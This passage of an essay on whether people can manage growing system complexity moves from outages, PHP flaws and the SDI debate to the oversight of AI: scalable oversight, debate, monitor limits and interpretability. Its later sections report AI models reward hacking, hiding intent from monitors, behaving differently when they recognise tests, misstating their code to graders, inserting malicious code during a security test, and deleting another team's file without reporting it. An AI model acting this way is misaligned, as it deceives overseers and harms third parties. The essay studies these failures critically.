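By then the fault had spread to a program that manages AWS's servers. The program has to renew its contact with each server every few minutes, and it couldn't do so without the database. When the database returned, the program had so many contacts to renew that its attempts expired before it could finish, and it added new attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and Nagle described much the same feedback in 1984. Engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several fixes, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which cleared the queues. Other backlogs kept parts of the service from working normally until almost twelve hours after the address record was restored.

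### A flaw that people already knew about

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives their history. In one, a request that reached its memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid. In the other, an error could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

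A developer had noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024. The security team suspected that attackers could exploit it but could not find a way. Each fix they considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was using AI in its research, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The fix came out 71 days later.

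The developers had therefore found the fault long before they understood what an attacker could do with it. Recovery was difficult because nobody can update all the servers that run PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) records that some site owners took their sites offline until they could install the patch. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that attacks began four days before the release and became widespread soon after it.

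The mass break-ins that many experts expected did not follow. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) admits expecting them and gives three reasons they didn't happen: the largest web hosts had received the fixes privately in advance, the flaws were hard to exploit, and people were lucky. Many servers remained unfixed. In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

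### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

Perrow thought that two properties together make such accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since there is time to correct most of its mistakes, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

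Adding safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact with the rest. Perrow thought better management might not help either. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but they must follow procedures strictly when parts are tightly coupled, and an organisation cannot easily have both. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

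Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, they found very young crews landing aircraft on a moving deck at short intervals. The crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and could report their own mistakes without being punished. They followed strict routines in normal conditions, but in an emergency the people who knew most took charge, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. If the Berkeley group was right, Perrow's conflict between obedience and improvisation can be solved in practice.

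The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's explained the evidence better. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many close calls in the records, some of them caused by safety measures. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland while keeping watch over a radar station that warned of missile attacks.

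The AWS outage fits Perrow's theory well. Each program followed a sensible rule, and the extra copies that made the fault possible were there for safety. Engineers recovered by limiting new work, which loosened the coupling and gave the queues time to clear. The CrowdStrike failure fits less well. A single mismatch had the same effect on every machine, and a staged release, the sort of discipline the Berkeley group admired, would have contained it.

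Both theories are hard to test. Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so people may be tempted to decide that a system had too much of both once it has failed. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, which might have lasted only until the next accident. The crews in those organisations could also practise the real task every day.

### A system nobody could try out

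In 1985 David Parnas, who had proposed information hiding, argued that the system planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", would never get that kind of practice. The programme followed President Reagan's 1983 call for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons research, but he resigned from a panel that advised the programme on computing. His *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) explained why nobody would be able to trust the software.

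He began with a difference between software and most other engineering. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold 15, because small changes in the load have small effects. A program has an enormous number of states, and a tiny change in its input can make it run completely different code. Two successful tests are therefore weak evidence about a case between them.

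In practice, programmers make software reliable by using and repairing it. Parnas wrote that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He gave three main reasons why SDI's programmers could not do the same.

- They could not write a reliable specification. The software had to tell warheads from decoys, and the enemy could change both on the day of the attack.
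- They could not test the system under realistic conditions, because only a large nuclear attack would provide them.
- They would have no time for repairs during a war that would last 30 to 90 minutes.

The attacker would also be trying to destroy or jam parts of the system. Parnas said he had seen software cope with broken components only when people could predict the likely failures, the failures were rare and independent, and the system had spare capacity and flexible deadlines. SDI would have none of these advantages. He said people could never "believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded," but he did not say that working software was logically impossible.

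Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, replied in a debate at MIT that a good overall design would solve the problem. He favoured a hierarchy of modules that people could build and test separately. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argued that a decentralised system would need simpler software. Bowyer's *“Star Wars” Revisited* (2002) summarises the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz answering "We can build it." Parnas agreed that modules help, but they cannot provide the missing test. When Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, mentioned the space shuttle's complex software, Parnas pointed out that NASA can delay a launch at the last second, but a president cannot ask the Soviet Union to delay a war.

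A more cautious reply survives in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. The unfinished *Statement on SDI* (1985) accepts that the difficulties were real, but objects that the critics had jumped to the conclusion that nobody could overcome them. It argues that software had caused far fewer failures than hardware in the space programme and was a small share of most military budgets, so there would be money for extra care. It admits that these comparisons were only impressions from newspapers. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the same files, adds that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This is a fair answer to anyone who claimed to have proved the task impossible. But verification needs a specification, and the space programme had used its software on many real flights.

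The government planned to answer the objection about testing with a National Test-Bed, a network that would simulate attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A treaty with the Soviet Union prevented it from deploying a system to test it. Simulation would have exposed many ordinary mistakes, but the simulator's programmers, like those who wrote the defence software, would have had to guess the enemy's tactics. If both groups had guessed wrong in the same way, the software would have passed, much as CrowdStrike's bad file passed a check based on the same false assumption.

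In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the "Star Wars" missile defence system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. The prediction was never tested, because the United States never built the full system. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and American planners turned to defences against smaller attacks. Some later missile defences have worked in combat, including Israel's Iron Dome, which has shot down thousands of short-range rockets. But Iron Dome's engineers could learn from each attack before the next one. Parnas's warning was about a system that could not be improved in this way, so Iron Dome's success does not disprove it.

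### Counting six escapes

People who distrust a new warning often point out how many old ones failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a rule for estimating a chance from a record of this kind. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose someone lists six warnings that computing would become unmanageable, and none came true. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a seventh warning a 1/8 chance of coming true. That is a high chance if the warning is about a catastrophe.

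The rule initially treats every possible underlying chance as equally likely and assumes that all the warnings share the same one. That describes these forecasts poorly. Metcalfe predicted that the internet would collapse largely because he misjudged how companies would pay for capacity, while Nagle had found a specific fault and reproduced it on a real network. The estimate also depends on which warnings are included. Adding Nagle's, which came true in 1986, makes s = 1 and n = 7 and raises the estimate to 2/9.

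The possibility that people repaired the problems weakens the argument further. If there was never any danger, six escapes are certain. If all six dangers were real and people had a 90 percent chance of repairing each one, the chance of escaping every time is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The record is therefore only about 1.9 times (1/0.53) as likely if there was no danger as if there was. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should now think there is about a 65 percent chance that there was no danger. This result depends heavily on how good people are at repair.

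| Real dangers that people repair in time | Chance of six escapes | Odds by which the record favours "no danger" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 64 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 1.1 to 1 |

Some of the dangers were probably real and others were not. Direct evidence of the problems is much more useful than a count of disasters that did not happen. For example, engineers measured how fast the routing tables were growing, and the year 2000 repair teams found actual faults, though far fewer than some experts had predicted.

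By the same calculation, if people repair 90 percent of such dangers, the next real one has only a one in ten chance of causing a disaster. That is a reason to expect repairs to work, but people still have to make them, and it applies only if the next danger can be repaired in similar ways. The PHP flaws have already revived the old argument. Six weeks after the release, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been a response to a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The alarm led many operators to install the repair, so the lack of a disaster cannot show which it was.

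### Which forecasts get remembered

Any list of famous warnings is a biased sample. Metcalfe ate his column in public when his forecast failed, and journalists still tell the story. Nagle was right, but mostly network engineers know about his forecast, because Jacobson's repair became a routine part of how computers send data.

Nobody has compiled a full list of warnings about computing, so there is no reliable base rate for how often they came true. The warnings people remember may be a biased sample. Suppose experts issued 100 warnings and 20 came true. If people remember half of the failed warnings but only a tenth of the correct ones, they will remember 40 failures and 2 successes, and warnings will seem to come true about 5 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way if people remember correct warnings that came before famous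 disasters. Many failed forecasts must also have disappeared because nobody found them interesting enough to repeat.

### When absorption worked

Absorption, in which systems grow more complex while each unit takes less effort to manage, worked best under four conditions. These conditions are generalisations from a few cases with known outcomes, so they are only a rough guide.

Engineers could manage telephone networks and TCP without following everything that happened inside them, because they could check the results against a stated aim. A telephone call either reaches the right person or it doesn't, and a sender using TCP can tell whether an acknowledgement has arrived. Where results were hard to check, as with the British laboratory program that miscalculated women's ages, a fault could persist while everything seemed to work. SDI would have had a clear general aim, but its programmers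 could not have turned that aim into a dependable specification.

The parts also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was examining them. CrowdStrike's tests missed a fault because they never used the input that triggered it, and a test with that input would have revealed it. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception. The company had installed software in about 11 million of them that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution while the test lasted. Repeating the test would never have exposed this, but researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The deception was deliberate, so it was not itself a failure to manage complexity.

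The first failures were usually small and recoverable. The internet's congestion collapses mainly inconvenienced researchers, who repaired the fault before businesses and hospitals depended on the network. CrowdStrike's failure was large from the start, but it left the data on the computers intact. But in 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the firm could not reverse the trades as a programmer can reverse a bad release. SDI's first full-scale failure would have happened during a nuclear war. Loukides (2024), in *Vacuum Tubes and Transistors*, uses the Knight case to argue that systems like Knight's must monitor themselves, alert people at the first sign of trouble, and have both automatic "circuit breakers" and a manual shutdown.

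Finally, repair kept pace with growth. CIDR slowed the growth of routing tables enough for operators to keep buying routers that could handle them. PHP's developers have a harder task, because AI is finding flaws in old code much faster than before. Between 1 July and 21 October 2026, they published 15 numbered flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Whittaker notes that reports are increasing but the number of contributors is about the same. AI helps the team check reports and group those with a common cause, but a person still works on every repair.

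## Can people still check what AI systems produce?

A programmer who wants to know why a payroll program underpaid someone can read the lines that calculate pay. Nobody wrote such lines for a large language model. The model is a formula whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure sets.

The weights start out random. The model predicts the next word in a piece of text, and a training program measures the error, L. The program then works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error and replaces each weight w with

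w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After repeating this over trillions of words, developers train the model further by rewarding answers that people or other programs score highly.

No simple test, like whether a telephone call reached the right person, covers everything a model may do. Developers can measure a model's prediction error exactly, but their goal is helpful and honest answers, and nobody has defined those precisely enough to check a model against the definition. AI companies publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but two careful readers could disagree about whether a particular answer complies. So people mostly check individual results, which is easy for some kinds of work and very hard for others.

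### Thirteen million lines that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the best case for checking what AI systems produce, because a computer can check proofs written in a language such as Lean. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic, whose Claude models did the work, reports that they wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. A person reading one line every second, 2,000 hours a year, would need almost two years to read them all.

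People don't have to check a Lean proof themselves, because every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule, and a fairly small program can check the steps mechanically. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Human referees had a much harder job with Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. After he announced it in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months on it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

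People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, whole numbers start at zero and subtraction among them never goes below it, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook can turn into a different claim, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it. This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A program also confirmed that Claude's version of the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

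An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom or by using Lean's placeholder for unfinished steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that the proof has no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. With those points settled, nobody needs to review the 29,500 intermediate theorems, because the final result would hold even if one of them meant something odd.

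OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 had to be stated more carefully. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables to meet a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible choices, and the hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI found a method whose running time grows more slowly than that. Running the method could not have confirmed this, because the claim is about how the time grows as n increases without limit. Confirming it required a proof, and Lean accepted a formal version.

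People checking the theorem's formal statement have to look at what it counts as an algorithm and as a unit of time. If it let a program multiply numbers of any length in a single step, the theorem might be true but of little interest. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which helped with the checking.

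A proof can be checked and still teach nobody anything. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But he thinks the technique will lighten the load on referees. Anthropic says a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow, but may be the only feasible way to keep up with mathematics produced by AI.

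The same method can verify software, and AI has made the proofs much easier to write, but the specification is still difficult. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer needs one more sentence, requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. A hospital's records system would need thousands of such sentences, and the hospital's staff would disagree about some of them.

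### Who reads the code?

Most companies rely on tests and human review. In The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the company says that AI generated 25 percent of its new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent by the time of the article, and that human developers reviewed it.

The share of code written by AI does not measure how much code there is to review. At Google, the share written by hand has fallen from three quarters in 2024 to one quarter. The total amount of code would have tripled if developers still wrote as much by hand as they did then, but it would be unchanged if AI had only replaced their typing.

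Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds that AI is automating parts of AI research but that humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's account that October, about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. This is good evidence that people were still involved but weaker evidence that they understood the code, because someone can steer a change by asking for it and approving the result. If the number of changes triples while the number of developers stays the same, each change can get only a third as much attention, even if people take part in the same share of changes.

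Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes spending days building a large feature with AI, which left colleagues an enormous set of changes to review. The bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, similarly calls reviewing the next bottleneck.

In 2025, Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more sets of code changes than teams that used it little, and their reviews took 91 percent longer. Some of that extra time was probably waiting rather than reading, and the teams may have differed in other ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much work AI added.

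Developers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced developers carried out 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Models have since improved so much that the measured slowdown is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at noticing how long they spend checking and correcting a model's work.

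*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, provides the most useful evidence on comprehension. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with a code library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer most needs. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who only had it produce the code. The experiment covered about an hour's work, so it is weak evidence about someone who works on the same program for years.

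AI agents could cause a new software crisis, much as Dijkstra thought powerful machines had caused the first, because people can now request far more code than they can understand. People also still have to decide what a program should do, which Brooks counted as an essential difficulty. If a company's staff approve changes they have not understood, the problems may not become apparent until someone has to repair one of those changes.

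Even before AI, companies could not read all their code. Tests, version control and staged releases work whether a person or an AI wrote the program, and AI can add tests that programmers never had time to write. These tools should catch most ordinary faults. They are weaker against security flaws, which may cause no trouble until an attacker finds them, and against misunderstood requests. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests will contain the same mistake and won't catch it.

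A model's description of its own code can mislead a reviewer too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. The model's explanations were so convincing that, on a quick reading, the automatic graders seemed to have marked its solutions as cheating by mistake. Closer reading showed that the model had stated slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The study was small and took only a couple of days, but it shows how a reviewer who reads only the explanation can approve code that does something else.

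### Work with no answer key

Much office work can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so somebody has to judge whether it is any good. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

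The models did best on clearly defined tasks. Epoch had already dropped one task, basic charting, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra, running a small experiment on other models, set their output length limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

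*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a problem for replacing the human graders with AI.

If the two sets of tasks were comparable, Fable's rise from 65 to 82 percent in a few weeks suggests that a model may soon pass. Such a model would make fewer mistakes, but each one could be harder to find. Graders who find faults in a third of the requirements know to read everything carefully, but after approving fifty reports in a row without a correction, they will probably read the next one faster.

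Scientific ideas can often be tested clearly, but the tests are slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in research. A model can propose a thousand hypotheses in an afternoon, but a laboratory that can test ten a month would need more than eight years to test them all.

### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. These methods usually rely on help from other AI systems, much as patients who can't judge a surgeon's work ask for a second opinion. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than both the chatbot alone and people working without it.

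In AI-assisted critique, the simplest method now in use, one model does the work, a second lists possible flaws, and a person checks each item on the list. Checking a listed flaw is usually easier than finding it. Developers can train the second model on work containing deliberately planted mistakes, because they know what it should find. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained this way caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often when a person worked alongside it. A person can dismiss a false report by looking at the code, but has no equally quick way to find a flaw that the model missed.

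Debate puts two models against each other in front of a human judge.

1. The models give opposing answers to a question.
2. One of them divides the argument for its answer into parts.
3. The other picks the part it considers wrong, and the first divides that part further.
4. They continue until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.
5. The judge decides that point, and the winner receives a reward in training.

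Halving an argument of 1,024 steps ten times leaves a single step. Programmers use the same method to find a bad change among a thousand, but they have a test that shows which half contains the fault, while an opponent in a debate has to know where it is. A dishonest model might build an argument so tangled that its opponent can tell the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. An opponent who picked one of 1,000 steps at random would find the faulty one about once in 1,000 debates.

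Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2025 work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate can work despite such arguments. In their version of debate, the second model estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the first model has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. The second model does not have to name the faulty step. Their guarantee holds only if tiny changes in the estimates would not change the argument's conclusion, and nobody knows how many important arguments meet that condition.

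Experiments with people have given mixed results. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 88 percent of the time after a debate between two models with access to the story, compared with 60 percent without help. The models could quote the story, and a program confirmed the quotations, so the judges could rely on them.

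*Confirmation bias* (2025) is more discouraging. Its participants knew that an AI system was right most of the time but not always, and the simple methods tested gave them no overall advantage. Seeing arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. But in a second study, people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. The paper also reanalysed data from more hopeful research and concluded that the human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

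### How far can a weaker overseer reach?

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated it as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is d points higher than its opponent's, its chance of winning is

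1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

An overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and a 9 percent chance against one rated 400 points higher. A player's rating in a game depends on its general ability, but some games favour the overseer, so a less capable overseer can still win them.

They also studied nested oversight, in which people trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use the stronger one to oversee the next. The table shows the chance that every step succeeds if the steps are equal in size and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent.

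| Total gap in ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800 points | 9% | 25% | 32% | 33% |

Smaller steps are safer, but each additional step is another chance to fail, so beyond some number, extra steps do more harm than good. The 400-point advantage here is hypothetical. Using advantages measured in real games, Engels and colleagues estimated that nested oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent in finding a backdoor hidden in code and 9.4 percent in a war game.

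Those are poor odds for any safeguard, and the result for code is especially worrying because code review is the work companies would most like to hand to AI. However, the games were artificial. A real overseer can run tests, keep logs and examine the same system many times, and it may be watching a system that isn't trying to deceive anyone. The estimates also came from models that are now well out of date. They are better evidence that oversight succeeds less often as the gap between overseer and system widens than of how often it would succeed in any actual workplace.

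*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead proposes making an agent act cautiously and using a statistical method to set how cautiously. It offers formal guarantees, but methods of this type generally assume that new situations resemble the ones used to set the level of caution. That is hard to ensure for an agent doing work that nobody has done before.

### Looking inside the model

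If the output is too hard to judge, people can try to examine how the model produced it. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes as it works. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they can see all of this activity, but they have to work out what the numbers represent.

Anthropic's interpretability team once hoped to explain neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that a full explanation has proven difficult and that the team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic now monitors its models in everyday use with systems based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

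A useful monitor may still be inadequate by itself. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would catch 90 of them, miss 10 and raise 9,999 false alarms. People would have to sort through all the alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. These rates are made up, but any detector that makes mistakes has this difficulty when the events it looks for are rare.

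The translations also need checking, because a fluent sentence about a model's internal activity can be wrong. Researchers can plant a known fact or aim in a model and see whether the tool reveals it, but they have to guess from the planted cases how the tool handles the rest. Interpretability has one advantage over reading a model's explanations: it doesn't rely on the model to describe itself honestly, which matters most for models that can recognise a test.

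### Will the overseers still know enough?

Bainbridge's warning that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails also applies to checking. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before they started using AI, but in only 22.4 percent of those they later examined without it.

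The drop is worrying, but the study was not a randomised experiment, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Examinations with AI found growths in 25.3 percent of patients, which was also lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. AI was presumably not making the doctors worse while they used it, so something besides lost skill had probably changed.

Programmers may be losing practice faster. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Experienced engineers have years of earlier practice to draw on, but Shen and Tamkin's quiz suggests that beginners who let AI write their code learn less from the work. A company may not notice this gap in skills for a decade, until its senior reviewers retire.

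People have lost skills to machines before without much harm. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures quickly by hand, but this hardly matters because calculators are reliable and anyone can check one against another. Mathematicians could likewise forget how to referee a long proof line by line if Lean does it better, but they would still need to understand what a theorem means in order to specify what should be proved. Programmers similarly need to write specifications, but they usually learn to write good ones by building programs and seeing what goes wrong. If AI builds the programs, they will need another way to learn.

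## What changes when the system can respond to being overseen?

An engineer who tests a router with ten thousand packets assumes it will treat the next ten thousand the same way. The router uses the same table whether an engineer or a customer sent the packet. A compiler likewise translates a program by the same rules in a test as in everyday use. Either may contain bugs, but a test with the right input will reveal them.

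Such tests work because the parts behave the same way whether or not anyone is examining them. This is one of the four conditions under which people have coped with growing complexity. Volkswagen deliberately broke this condition in its diesel cars. A language model may break it because of how developers train it, even if nobody planned for that.

### Training for the score

When developers reward a model for high-scoring answers, the score is only a proxy for what they want. A program that returns the expected answers to a few test questions without solving the problem scores as well as a real solution. Scoring well without doing what the designers intended is called reward hacking.

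Suppose honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time, cheats pass 95 percent of the time, and one attempt in 100 is initially a cheat. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt by its pass rate, the ratio of cheats to honest attempts grows by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, per round. After ten rounds half of the attempts are cheats, and after twenty rounds 99 percent are. These numbers are invented and real training is more complicated, but it also pushes toward the attempts that pass more often.

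Developers can use a monitor to look for cheats and count them as failures. In this example, cheating would then decline if the monitor caught more than about 37 percent of cheats. But the cheats it missed would still pass, so training would favour the kinds that were hardest to catch. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes an experiment with this result, in which Bowen Baker and colleagues trained agents against a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Under heavy training, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

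Repeated testing also leaves a compiler mostly with the bugs that its tests miss, but it doesn't make those bugs more common.

### Recognising a test

A model can respond to a test only if something distinguishes the test from real work. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96 percent of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study.

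A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and a careful person might also wonder about an odd request. The figure doesn't show that the model acted differently as a result, either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more direct evidence on whether awareness of a test changes behavior. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits, and a judge model scored whether that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

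Researchers can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing that awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing it made covert harmful behaviour more common, while adding it made such behaviour less common. This is what one would expect if tests make models look better behaved than they are, though the models studied were older.

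Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during one of AISI's security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, all with internet access on and the usual security safeguards off. AISI says no harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

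The excuse that a model thought the people in a test were simulated is hard to assess from outside. If it did think so, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulations is dangerous to them.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognized the test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 percent of the time and said so in 11 percent of interactions.

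### Cheating alone and in company

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

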